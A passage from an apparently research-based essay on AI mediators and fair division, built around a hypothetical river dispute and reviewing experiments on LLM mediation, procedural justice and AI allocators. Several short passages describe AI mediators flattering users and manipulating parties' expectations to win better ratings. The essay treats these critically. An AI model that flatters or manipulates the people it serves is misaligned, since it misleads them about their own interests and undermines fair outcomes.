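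Another partial solution is for the mediator to bundle many decisions together and limit how often each party may claim to care a great deal. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that if the decisions are similar and unrelated, the loss from lying becomes very small when there are enough of them. Two districts that share a river for decades and argue over many canals and seasons are closer to this situation than two farmers who trade once.

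Many people are more honest than the parties in these models, and many others haven't worked out how to lie to their advantage. Experiments with real people are therefore more informative than the models about how AI mediators perform today.

### AI and human mediators in a live dispute

Hale and Gratch ran the most direct comparison so far. They had 164 Americans play an online seller in a dispute with an angry customer who had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and thought the wrong one had arrived. The customer wanted a refund, the seller blamed the customer for misreading the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o always played the customer, and participants learned this only afterwards.

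Each dispute had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. The 50 human mediators were recruited online and had no professional training. The AI mediator ran on GPT-5 models from August 2025, so a current system might do better. Both kinds of mediator were told to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, and to intervene over problems such as personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstandings or unreasonable demands. They were also told to help the parties find agreements that benefited both. Only the AI was told to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement.

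| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Ended without agreement | 47.3% | 54.2% | 58.0% |

These differences in agreement are small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.53). Judged by acceptance alone, the experiment doesn't show that either kind of mediator helped.

The AI mediator did seem to calm people down. Another LLM rated the emotion in each message on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the sellers' negative emotions fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after, and their positive emotions rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither changed significantly after the human mediators' messages. To check whether people were calming down on their own, Hale and Gratch had the AI mark where it would have stepped in during the unmediated disputes. They found no significant change at those points. The emotion ratings are rough.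 They agreed moderately with human ratings of anger (a correlation of 0.58) and hardly at all with human ratings of fear.

The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. In a typical message, a human mediator told both sides that they would have to make some compromises. The AI proposed, for example, that the buyer apologize briefly in exchange for a revised review and 20 percent store credit. Hale and Gratch suggest that LLMs may naturally lean towards evaluative mediation. If so, an AI told to be neutral and let the parties work things out may still shape the terms.

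To test whether these suggestions produced better deals, Hale and Gratch had every seller divide 100 points among four issues before the dispute, by how much each mattered to them: the refund, the two reviews and an apology. A seller's score was the total points on the issues they won, or zero if the dispute ended without agreement. The AI buyer always put 57 points on the refund. There was more room for trades when a seller's priorities were very different from the buyer's.

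Where there was more room, parties tended to earn more joint points with an AI mediator than with a human one, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Sellers scored significantly higher with the AI (p = 0.04), but buyers didn't (p = 0.16). Since failed disputes counted as zero, the advantage could come from more agreements, better agreements or both. The analysis compared the AI only with novice human mediators, so it doesn't show that the AI created more value than having no mediator.

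The scores are based on unstable preferences. When sellers stated their priorities again afterwards, the correlation with their earlier answers was only 0.58. Some may have changed their minds during the argument, and others may have picked the first numbers without much thought. Either way, a mediator optimizing for what people said at the start would have aimed for something many of them no longer quite wanted.

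Hale and Gratch report no measure of fairness, and joint points don't show how evenly a deal divides them. If the buyer gets a full refund and both sides remove their reviews, the buyer scores 73 and a seller with average priorities scores about 30. If the seller's review stays up instead, the buyer scores 57 and the same seller 46. The joint total is about 103 in both cases. Since the researchers had both sides' priorities, they could have compared how evenly the AI-mediated and human-mediated deals divided the points.

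It is also unclear how far the results apply to disputes between two people. The scenario comes from an earlier collection of disputes, about one in five of which ended without agreement. In this study roughly half did, even without a mediator, which suggests that the AI buyer was unusually difficult or that people treated it differently than they would a person.

### Tests on transcripts and simulated parties

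Earlier studies tested whether LLMs write good mediator messages, without letting the messages affect a dispute. In 2024 Tan and colleagues gave LLMs and people the same prepared disputes. According to Hale and Gratch, the LLMs were better at choosing a suitable type of intervention and at writing persuasive messages. In a similar study, Hale, Gratch and others had an LLM comment on recorded disputes, and outside raters preferred its messages to those of novice human mediators. These results made live experiments worth trying, but a message can impress a reader without helping the people in the dispute. The studies also produced no new deals whose fairness could be measured.

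Other researchers use LLMs to play the parties as well, which lets them run thousands of disputes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, simulated more than 14,000 mediations based on 330 real civil disputes in China. Their mediator had to identify the points in dispute, cite the relevant law and propose a solution, which the parties could discuss and then accept or reject. The researchers measured how often all parties accepted, how satisfied they were, how far their positions had converged and how likely they were to go to court.

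In the standard version, 82 percent of mediations succeeded. When the researchers had an LLM rewrite the cases to add or intensify a conflict over resources, success fell to 47 percent. Every other kind of conflict they added also lowered success, to between 68 percent for outside events such as natural disasters and 36 percent for misconduct, so part of the drop may come from adding conflict of any kind. Still, only misconduct lowered success more than competition over resources did.

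The simulations also produced high rates of agreement with only moderate satisfaction. When all the parties were programmed to put others' interests first, 97 percent of mediations succeeded, but average satisfaction was 53 out of 100. When all were programmed to look for solutions that served everyone, 99 percent succeeded and average satisfaction was 61. Chen and colleagues interpret the first result as surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly while giving up what they wanted. That is plausible, though an LLM playing an unhappy litigant is weak evidence about real litigants. Even legal experts agreed only loosely with each other when they judged the parties' satisfaction.

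Fairness comes up only in a check on realism, and nobody assessed whether the final terms were fair. Legal experts compared 20 simulated mediations with versions that other experts had reconstructed by hand, and judged them on 18 points, including the mediator's awareness of fairness. On awareness of fairness, they preferred the reconstructed version in a quarter of the cases and the simulated one in a tenth, and the rest were ties.

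Liu and colleagues tested two mediators in six harder negotiations with several parties and issues, adapted from training exercises at Harvard Law School. One mediator had only general instructions about when and how to speak. The other looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, poor reasoning and failures to communicate, and then chose a strategy to deal with them. The researchers mainly measured how much consensus changed over the conversation.

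When the parties were competitive, consensus rose by 6.8 percentage points without a mediator, 7.0 with the basic one and 10.7 with the more sophisticated one. When the parties preferred to avoid difficult topics, mediation seemed to hinder consensus, which rose by 17.5 points without a mediator, 14.3 with the basic one and 13.3 with the more sophisticated one. Liu and colleagues didn't measure fairness, and they call equity in AI-mediated conversations an open challenge.

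They also had an LLM rate the quality of each intervention, and the ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether consensus then improved. Consensus often fell right after a highly rated message, sometimes because parties were set in their positions and rejected good suggestions, and sometimes because the mediator had exposed a hidden disagreement. On the river, the mediator might expose one by asking what happens in a drought. That question would lower the consensus score that day, so training a mediator to raise the score would teach it not to ask such questions.

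## Does a fair procedure make an agreement legitimate and lasting?

Since the bargaining formulas disagree and the parties may hide what they want, a mediator could concentrate on running fair talks and leave the division to the districts. People who defend this aim claim that parties accept and keep an agreement when they think the procedure was fair, a claim researchers can test. They also claim that a fair procedure makes the result rightful. The two claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for the first doesn't establish the second, because people sometimes accept results that wrong them.

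### What makes a procedure seem fair

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker started this line of research in the 1970s. They distinguished *process control*, or control over which evidence and arguments are heard, from *decision control*, or control over the result. Parties to a trial have some process control but no decision control. In mediation they also have decision control, because either party can refuse to sign.

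In one of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, students in a mock business competition were accused of stealing ideas. Whether they won or lost, they thought a trial was fairer when each side's lawyer presented its own case than when an investigator gathered the evidence for both. Thibaut and Walker believed that people want process control mainly because it helps them get the result they deserve.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) that this was only part of the explanation, because people also learn where they stand in a group from how an authority treats them. In their account, people care about having a *voice*, meaning a chance to tell their side, and about whether the person in charge is neutral, treats them with respect and seems to mean well.

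Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with 179 students who had to meet a goal on a work task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. In *Action or opportunity*, a later experiment with 100 students, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair students thought the procedure was, but speaking did not.

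Real disputants show a similar pattern. Wissler, in *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* (1995), interviewed 281 people who had been through mediation, a trial or both in four courts around Boston. Features of the process, such as whether it was thorough and let them tell their story, accounted for 65 percent of the variation in how they rated the process. Measures of the outcome accounted for 30 percent, and the share of the claim that the plaintiff won was almost unrelated to those ratings. Ratings of the outcome depended much more on the outcome (74 percent) than on the process (46 percent), so a good hearing didn't stop people from recognizing a bad result. But all these answers came from the same interviews, and people who were pleased with the experience overall may have rated everything highly.

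### When a good hearing hides a bad deal

Suppose an AI mediator spends hours with downstream's farmers, summarizes their worries accurately, thanks them, and then presents the same 89–11 offer upstream would have made anyway. If the farmers resemble the students who spoke too late, they will think better of the procedure than if nobody had asked them. Robert MacCoun, who reviewed this research in 2005, called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" because authorities can use it to placate people. LLMs make placating people easier because they can hear everyone out at length at very little cost.

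A fair procedure doesn't always lead people to accept the outcome. In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Folger found that people who had a voice and still did badly could end up more resentful than people who had none, which he called the frustration effect. But that resentment protects only people who realize they have done badly, and the downstream party may not, because it doesn't know how much less the upstream party would have settled for.

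Perceived legitimacy is therefore different from justified legitimacy. People perceive a result as legitimate when they think they ought to accept it, and its legitimacy is justified when they are right to think so. John Rawls, whose idea Stulberg borrowed, described one kind of case in which a fair procedure is enough to justify the result. If people freely make a series of fair bets, whoever ends up with the money is entitled to it, because there is no other standard for who should have it. A criminal trial does have another standard, which is whether the defendant committed the crime, so a perfectly conducted trial can still convict an innocent person.

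The river dispute has features of both. If every division from 65–35 to 90–10 were equally just, fair talks could settle the matter. But if downstream needs 20 units for drinking water, that need is a separate standard for judging the outcome, and an 89–11 split is wrong however well the talks were run. Even Rawls's gamblers have to start from a fair position, and the districts don't if upstream has just built a dam to strengthen its bargaining position.

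A fair procedure still helps justify an agreement. A district that freely chose a 75–25 split has less to complain about than one that had the same split forced on it. People who speak for themselves can also correct a mediator who has misunderstood what they need.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether parties consented freely. McEwen and Maiman (1984), in *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, suggested looking at whether parties ever reject tentative agreements. In the Maine courts they studied, about 35 percent of mediations ended without agreement. By this test, a very high settlement rate is a warning sign, although a mediator who aims for acceptance would count it as success. McEwen and Maiman also held that a weak party who accepts an unfair settlement bears some responsibility for it, because that party could have said no. This is easier to accept in a small claims court, where a party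 who says no gets a trial, than on a river where a downstream party who says no goes back to 10 units.

### Do people keep mediated agreements?

McEwen and Maiman's study is the best-known evidence that consent leads people to comply. They followed contested claims of up to $800 in six courts and analyzed the 316 cases in which the defendant ended up owing something. They relied mostly on plaintiffs to report what defendants had paid. If a debt was still outstanding at the first interview, they checked again after six to eighteen months.

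| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full | Paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated agreement | 114 | 80.7% | 7.0% |
| Agreement without a mediator | 29 | 48.3% | 13.8% |
| Trial after failed mediation | 36 | 61.1% | 25.0% |
| Trial only | 137 | 44.5% | 35.0% |

Many of these people had no choice about mediation, which reduces the concern that cooperative people both choose mediation and pay their debts. Some judges sent every contested case to a mediator, and on some days no mediator was available. Among defendants in cases where the parties reported no choice, 75 percent of those sent to mediation paid in full, compared with 44 percent of those sent straight to trial. The mediation group includes those who failed to agree and went on to trial.

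The courts didn't assign cases at random, so that comparison isn't a true experiment. It also leaves out defendants who won. Someone with a good defense might win at trial and drop out of the figures. In mediation, the same person might agree to pay a small sum, pay it promptly, and be counted.

The terms were easier to meet, too. Mediated agreements averaged 55 percent of the original claim, compared with 80 percent for judgments. About 35 percent of agreements, with or without a mediator, required immediate payment, compared with 9 percent of judgments. When McEwen and Maiman held these differences constant, along with the defendant's income and other factors, a judgment still lowered the chance that a defendant would pay anything by about 11 percentage points. Among defendants who paid something, a judgment made no significant difference to whether they paid in full.

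They also asked defendants whether the result was fair. Of those who had agreed to terms they considered fair, 83 percent paid in full, compared with 75 percent of those who had agreed to terms they considered unfair. After a trial, the figures were 63 and 46 percent. Defendants were more likely to pay in full under a deal they considered unfair than under a judgment they considered fair. People seem to keep agreements even when they consider the terms unfair. That is useful to anyone who wants agreements to last, but it also means that if an 89–11 deal lasted, this wouldn't show that downstream thought it fair.

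The psychologist Neil Vidmar argued instead that compliance is high because defendants who admit owing part of a debt are more likely both to settle and to pay. McEwen and Maiman, in *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics*, reanalyzed some of Vidmar's data from Ontario and concluded that mediation mattered more than the type of case. Vidmar, in *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded the opposite.

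In Boston, Wissler found hardly any difference. The rate of full payment was 62 percent after mediation, 60 percent after a trial and 71 percent after a failed mediation followed by a trial. She reached a much smaller share of the people who had only had a trial, which could have made trials look better. But she reached most of the people whose mediation had failed, and they paid just as reliably. Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes*, which combines results from several studies, also reports only a small and statistically insignificant effect on compliance in small claims. The large gap in Maine may therefore owe a good deal to how its courts worked.

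### Fair talks and lasting peace

Civil wars are more like a conflict over a river than disputes over unpaid bills are, because the parties have to go on living with each other and often no court can enforce the deal. In *Equality Matters*, Albin and Druckman (2012) studied 16 peace agreements signed between 1979 and 1996. They rated how transparent the talks were, whether those with a stake had a voice, whether every party could influence the process, and whether the parties accepted proposals freely. They also rated how far the terms reflected equality, proportionality, compensation for past burdens, and need.

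Wagner and Druckman (2016) report the ratings for each case in *Drivers of Durable Peace*. An agreement counted as stable if large-scale fighting stopped and peacekeepers could leave within two years without fear that it would restart. Stability correlated with fair procedure (0.67) and with equality in the terms (0.73). Fair procedure and equality also correlated with each other (0.60), and Albin and Druckman concluded that equality accounted for the link between fair procedure and stability. Holding equality constant reduces the correlation between fair procedure and stability to about 0.42, which could be chance in a sample of 16.

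Fair procedure is not the only thing that affects whether an agreement lasts. Nicaragua's 1987 agreement and Angola's 1991 agreement had the same scores for fair procedure and for equality, but Nicaragua's got the highest rating for stability and Angola's got the lowest. Angola was a much harder case, scoring 4 to Nicaragua's 1 on an index of difficulty that counts such things as hostile neighbors and natural resources that can pay for a war. Across the 16 agreements, harder cases tended to be less stable, with a correlation of −0.66. It may also be easier to hold fair talks where peace was likely anyway, and historians may describe talks more kindly when they know that the peace held.

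All 16 wars had also reached an agreement that foreign governments or organizations were expected to help carry out, so the sample can't show whether fair procedures make agreement more likely. *Justice Matters* (Druckman and Wagner, 2019), a larger study of 50 peace agreements from 1957 to 2008, has the same limitation but supports the main finding. It found that procedural fairness was linked to fair terms, which were linked in turn to stable agreements and lasting peace.

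If that path is right, fair talks help mainly by producing better terms, and a mediator who ran fair talks that ended in an 89–11 split would have little reason to expect the benefit. Equal treatment and shared political power went with stability, but equal obligations to disarm didn't seem to help. The findings therefore don't mean that the districts should split the river equally.

### Agreements made under pressure

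A mediator with money or an army can get parties to sign an agreement when a fair procedure alone would not. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without Peace?*, examined international crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediation helped the parties settle in the short run but could leave them with a less durable agreement than they would have reached without it. The parties sign partly because of what the mediator offers or threatens. When the mediator later loses interest or influence, the terms no longer suit them.

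Rwanda is his most painful example. In *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (2013), Beardsley describes how outside powers pushed the government and the rebels into the 1993 Arusha Accords and promised peacekeepers to guarantee them. The force arrived slowly and was weaker than expected. Extremist militias that had been deliberately left out of the talks carried out the 1994 genocide. In Wagner and Druckman's data, the Arusha talks score almost exactly average for procedural fairness.

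Beardsley doesn't reject pressure altogether. After gentler mediation had failed in Bosnia, NATO bombing and hard bargaining stopped the killing in 1995, though the peace remained fragile. In Aceh, Indonesia, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari had no means of pressuring anyone, but he helped broker an agreement that turned a rebel movement into a political party. However, a tsunami and the army's gains had already made both sides readier to settle.

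The statistics are hard to interpret because powerful mediators tend to go where the violence is worst, while mediators without power often succeed where the parties already want peace. Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006) found in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* that mediators who used threats and rewards had the strongest effect on whether the parties signed a formal agreement, while those who mainly helped them communicate did more to reduce tension in the long run. *Sticks and carrots for peace* re-examined the published evidence on crises between states and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Crises were more stable after mediation with threats and rewards than after no mediation, though the advantage faded after several years. Mediation without threats and rewards made no detectable difference.

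An AI mediator has no army, but whoever deploys it may have other leverage. If a development bank offered the two districts an AI mediator and made a loan depend on the result, the districts might sign to get the loan. The agreement would then be at risk once they had spent the money.

### Evidence from rivers, forests and fisheries

Few studies follow mediated water agreements to see whether they last, and people tend to celebrate the agreements when they are signed. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Calm After the Storm* (1981) called the settlement of a long dispute over energy and water on the Hudson River the biggest triumph yet for environmental mediation, before anyone could know whether it would last. In *The Dispute Resolver's Role Within a Dispute System Design*, Amsler (2017) blames a culture of confidentiality for much of the lack of research on mediation and similar processes,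 but notes that researchers could publish combined results without exposing anyone.

Better evidence comes from research on communities that manage a resource themselves, a field that the political economist Elinor Ostrom did much to establish. The economist Pranab Bardhan surveyed 480 farmers in 48 irrigation systems in southern India. Farmers who said most farmers had helped make the water rules had a higher opinion of the rules, and of how well others followed them, than those who said the local elite or the government had made the rules. Where a government agency allocated the water, farmers reported frequent violations. The government may have stepped in where farmers were already failing to cooperate, so the survey can't show that helping to make the rules led farmers to follow them better.

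An experiment in rural Colombia avoids some of that problem. Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis (2000) had villagers play a game in which each person gained by overusing a shared resource, but everyone lost if all of them did. Some groups could talk between rounds, and others faced a weakly enforced outside rule. The groups that talked did better, even though nothing they agreed was binding. The outside rule would have been good for everyone if people had followed it, but it seemed to make them think more about their own interests. A technically excellent division of the river might fail in the same way if the districts think a computer imposed it on them.

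### How people judge an AI system's procedure

Early research on fair-division software found this kind of resistance. In 2017 Min Kyung Lee and Su Baykal had groups divide things using algorithms with mathematically proven fairness properties. About a third of the participants thought the results were less than fair. Some had found it hard to turn their preferences into numbers. Others had wanted to be generous or to use a different idea of fairness, which the software didn't allow. In a second experiment, people rated the algorithm's divisions as less fair than ones they reached by discussion.

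Lee and colleagues tried to improve the procedure in a 2019 study. They explained the algorithm's fairness standard, showed people how each person's preferences had led to the division, and finally let the group change it. Explaining the standard alone didn't make the division seem fairer. Showing how it came about had mixed effects, partly because people could now see who had done better. Letting the group adjust the division consistently made it seem fairer. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, people wanted decision control. Mediation by definition gives the parties this control, but an AI mediator provides it in practice only if they can change its draft.

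Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) found that Americans considered a hypothetical AI judge less fair than a human one, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons people could follow. These studies predate the everyday use of chatbots, so attitudes may have changed. Bergen and Kraus's students came to trust their AI interviewer, but people can be comfortable in an interview without thinking that a final agreement is fair.

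Unequal power makes it harder for an AI system to give people a voice. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 Koreans into 24 groups, each with three seniors and one junior, and had them make two business decisions. Some groups had no AI. In others, an LLM posted its own arguments against whatever the majority was coming to favor. In the rest, the LLM also took private messages from the junior, reworded them and posted them as its own, so that nobody could tell them from the LLM's arguments.

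The private channel increased participation, but it left juniors feeling less safe to speak up and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because they thought a machine had written them, and the juniors watched the group ignore their views. When the system only made its own arguments, juniors felt less marginalized and more satisfied, apparently because disagreement had become more normal.

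Human mediators often pass on a party's concerns without naming the party. Suppose the downstream side's negotiator privately asks an AI mediator to raise the risk of drought in this way. The upstream side may dismiss the point as the software being cautious, but naming the downstream side would expose its weakness. The mediator could explain this trade-off and let the party decide, for each message, whether to be named.

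In all three conditions, about 80 percent of final decisions went the way the seniors wanted. The juniors who felt better when the AI system argued with their seniors had gained hardly any influence over the result, like the students who gave their opinion after the experimenter had set the goal. The study had only 24 juniors across the three conditions, and its groups weren't negotiating. The juniors also had no veto, whereas downstream does, so upstream has to take downstream's objections seriously if it wants a signature, unless it believes downstream will sign anyway.

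## Do people prefer the arrangements that serve them best?

The AI system that argued with the seniors in Lee and Lee's study was a success as measured by satisfaction. This measure has some merit, because people care how a negotiation feels, and their feelings affect whether they will deal with each other again. But satisfaction depends only loosely on the terms of a deal. In one experiment with an AI allocator, players rated one rule higher than another even though they earned less in total under it.

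### What negotiators value

Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) put the question in their title, *What do people value when they negotiate?*, to 103 students, negotiation practitioners and members of the public around Boston. Half didn't mention the tangible terms of a deal, and those who did rated the terms no more important than their other concerns. Negotiation scholars then sorted the answers, and four kinds of feeling emerged: about the outcome, about oneself (such as saving face), about the process (such as being listened to) and about the relationship (such as trust). The resulting questionnaire, the *Subjective Value Inventory*, has four questions on each.

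Curhan and colleagues tested this by having 104 business students negotiate in pairs over the sale of some recycling equipment, with each side scored in points. The correlation between students' feelings about the outcome and their points was only 0.25, so points accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in those feelings. The other three kinds of feeling did not correlate significantly with points.

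Students could judge their results only roughly because they didn't know what the other side would have accepted. Real negotiators rarely find this out either, and the downstream party doesn't learn it when it signs for 11 units.

Satisfaction better predicted what people wanted to do next. Weeks later, the students rated their former opponents as possible teammates for a graded exercise. Those who had come away more satisfied gave higher ratings, but the number of points they had earned made no difference.

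Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, followed negotiators through two rounds. People who felt better after the first round did better economically in the second, both individually and jointly, even after controlling for the first round's economic results. Similarly, Curhan, Elfenbein and Gavin Kilduff found in 2009 that how people felt about negotiating a job offer predicted how satisfied they were with the job a year later, but the economic terms they had won did not.

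These studies compare people who happened to feel good with people who didn't, and some of those who felt good may already have been easier to get on with or better at negotiating. Even so, the two districts will have to bargain again, and it would help if they could tolerate each other.

### Expectations and first offers

People judge a deal partly by what they expected to get. Curhan and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators who focused on their aspirations got better results but were less happy with them. In 2002 Adam Galinsky and colleagues found that people whose first offer was accepted immediately were less satisfied than people who had to haggle, even when their terms were better. The immediate acceptance apparently made them think they could have asked for more.

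This could happen to the upstream district. If it opens with 89–11 and downstream signs immediately, upstream has almost the best deal it could get, but its negotiators may still wonder whether they could have got 90–10. A mediator could make either side more satisfied without changing how much water anyone gets. If it wanted a good rating from upstream, it would have a reason to make downstream hesitate for a few hours. It could please downstream by warning early on that the talks would probably fail, so that 11 units came as a relief.

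### Is satisfaction worth aiming for?

The parties usually know their own interests better than a mediator does, and their satisfaction can reflect things that no formula includes, such as whether the downstream negotiator can face the farmers at home. *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences*, a book chapter on this research, argues that negotiators should care about their feelings because those feelings have objective consequences. Satisfaction also matters for its own sake, since most people would rather leave a negotiation with their dignity.

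But people may be content with a bad deal because they can't picture a better one. The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that people who have been deprived for years learn to want little, so their contentment is a poor guide to how well off they are. A district that has been short of water for a generation might be delighted with 11 units. The ratings also leave out the fishing village downstream of both districts.

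Another risk, specific to AI mediators, is that a company can train them on users' ratings, which flattery can easily raise. The AI interviewer in Bergen and Kraus's study already agreed with people too much, though nobody had instructed it to.

### An allocator that learned to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, tried training a system on what people prefer in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Groups of four played an investment game. One player started every round with 10 coins, and the other three each started with the same number, from 2 to 10 depending on the group. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule divided it among the players.

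The AI allocator was trained on neural networks that imitated human players. In pilot tests, people's votes had depended mostly on how much a rule paid them relative to their starting coins, so the imitation players voted on that basis. The allocator learned to win as many of their votes as possible. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which rule to use in a final set of rounds, also played for money.

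| Rival rule | What a player gets from the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | An equal share | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 1.6 times what the player put in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | A share based on the fraction of their own coins they put in | 54.5% |
| Human referee | Whatever a trained former player decides | 62.4% |

The human referees earned £2 for every vote, so they were trying to please people too. The AI's rule was closest to the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. When the starting amounts were most unequal, people liked these two rules about equally. *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a later account of this work, adds that when everyone started with the same amount, the AI overpaid people who gave generously, presumably so they would learn sooner that giving was profitable.

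In most of these groups, three poorer players could outvote a richer one. Koster and colleagues also trained an allocator on simulated players who cared only about their own returns, and it paid mostly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and 57.2 percent of people voted for the original allocator over this one. The majority needed the richest player's coins, so it had a reason to treat that player decently. A small group of herders with nothing the majority needs would not have that protection, and Koster and colleagues warn that their method could favor a majority over a minority.

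### Sharing a pool that can run dry

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) went on to study a problem closer to a fishery or an aquifer. Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round, an allocator hands out units, and each player decides how many to keep and how many to return. The returned units grow by a factor of 1.4 and go back into the pool, which holds at most 200. If the pool runs out, it can't recover. The *surplus* is the total that the players keep over the whole game.

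If the allocator gives each player 50 units, each can keep about 14, and the rest will grow back to 200. A player who keeps all 50 earns more than three times as much in that round, but the pool falls to 150, leaving less for everyone in the next round.

The researchers compared several ways of dividing the pool, using one formula. If the pool holds R units, then:

offer to a player = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (that player's share of all units returned in the last round)

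The number w sets the balance between equality and reward. When w is 1, everyone gets the same number of units, and when it is 0, people get units in proportion to what they returned. The mixed rule sets w at one half. If the pool is full, a player who returned 10 percent of last round's units gets 50 under the equal rule, 20 under the proportional rule and 35 under the mixed rule.

The AI allocator didn't have to follow this formula. It learned to maximize the surplus by playing the game with neural networks that imitated people. In the first experiment, 640 people in groups of four then played 40 rounds under one of the four rules. The table shows inequality as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person earns everything.

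| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted | Were all four players still taking part? | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | Yes | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | Yes | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | Never | Just under 0.4 |
| AI allocator | 65% | In 55% of these games | Just over 0.2 |

Under the equal rule, players could keep everything without losing their share of the next round, and the pool usually collapsed. Inequality was low because everyone ended up with little. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing got nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and were permanently excluded. Often only one player was left to maintain the pool. The AI allocator produced a surplus about 150 percent greater than the proportional rule, with less inequality.

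It did this by rewarding players who returned more when the pool was low and sharing more equally as the pool filled up. It often cut off players who kept too much, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. Equality wasn't part of its goal, and it seems to have shared more equally because players with something to return helped refill the pool.

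### Why players liked the simpler rule

The AI allocator was hard to explain, so Koster and colleagues designed a simple rule that behaved much like it. They kept the formula but set w = (R/200)²², so that w depended on how full the pool was. When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units w is about a third, at 180 it is about a tenth, and at 150 it is nearly zero, which makes the rule practically proportional.

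In the second experiment, the simple rule and the AI allocator produced similar surpluses, both larger than the proportional rule's, but the simple rule divided its surplus more equally than the AI allocator did. The researchers then trained a new AI allocator on all the data they had gathered. In a third experiment, with 80 groups under each, the new allocator produced a larger surplus than the simple rule (p < 0.05), but the simple rule still divided its surplus more equally (p < 0.001).

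Players nevertheless preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. If the developers had compared the two systems by surplus alone, they would have chosen the AI allocator, which players liked less.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people preferred what was worse for them, because a more equal rule can produce less in total and still be better for most people. Suppose one rule leaves four players with 200, 100, 100 and 40 units, and another leaves each of them with 105. The first produces more, but three of the four do better under the second. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also describes simulations that rewarded the allocator for equality as well as surplus.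 The more weight equality received, the smaller the surplus became.

The difference in how the allocators were explained is a bigger problem for interpreting the ratings. The researchers told players that the simple rule would share widely when the pool was full and favor those who returned the most when it was low. They gave only the AI allocator's goal, which was for all players to make as much money as possible, and deliberately made this description less informative. Players may therefore have liked the simple rule because it was more equal, because it was simpler, or because the researchers had explained how it worked. Each group also rated only the allocator it had played with, so no player chose between the two after trying both.

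A fourth experiment suggests that experience also affects the surplus. When groups played three games in a row, the surplus grew from the first game to the third under the AI allocator but shrank under the proportional rule. The researchers collected ratings only in the second and third experiments, so it isn't clear whether people would also have come to like the AI allocator more.

In an irrigation scheme, the simple rule would let farmers work out why they got less water this week and what to do about it, a practical advantage that the surplus doesn't measure. They could also see what they might object to, such as the rule being harshest on people who return little when water is scarce. Some of those people might be selfish, but others might have had too little to begin with.

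### Pools that overlap

In many real systems, people draw on several resource pools at once. A farmer may share a well with one set of neighbors and a canal with another. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates networks in which every participant has a pool and also takes part in their neighbors' pools. Participants either contribute or don't, and they change their behavior according to how much it benefits them. Someone with too few resources can't contribute even if they want to.

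Equal division again failed, and cooperation fell to almost nothing. Proportional division kept about half the participants cooperating, but the Gini coefficient reached about 0.65. On networks where a few participants had very many connections, an AI planner that controlled only how each pool was divided brought cooperation close to 100 percent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

Oin and colleagues then replaced the planner with simpler rules that did nearly as well. In networks with a few well-connected participants, the best simple rule kept people at the edges from falling too low to contribute, rewarded contributions from those in the middle, and stopped the best-connected from accumulating too much.

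No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would like these rules. A well-connected farmer might well object to being given a different rule than the neighbors, even if it kept the whole system going. The DeepMind experiments give some reason to think people would accept such a rule more readily if they understood it, but all the players in those experiments were under the same rule.

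### Dividing a donation with an AI facilitator

The allocators in these experiments decided who got what. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems in a role much closer to a mediator's, helping groups of three decide how to divide real donations between charities. In each of three rounds, each member privately divided a budget between three charities. The group then discussed the division by text for five minutes, and each member privately divided the budget again. Donations totaled $7,200, and groups that agreed more closely had more say over where the money went.

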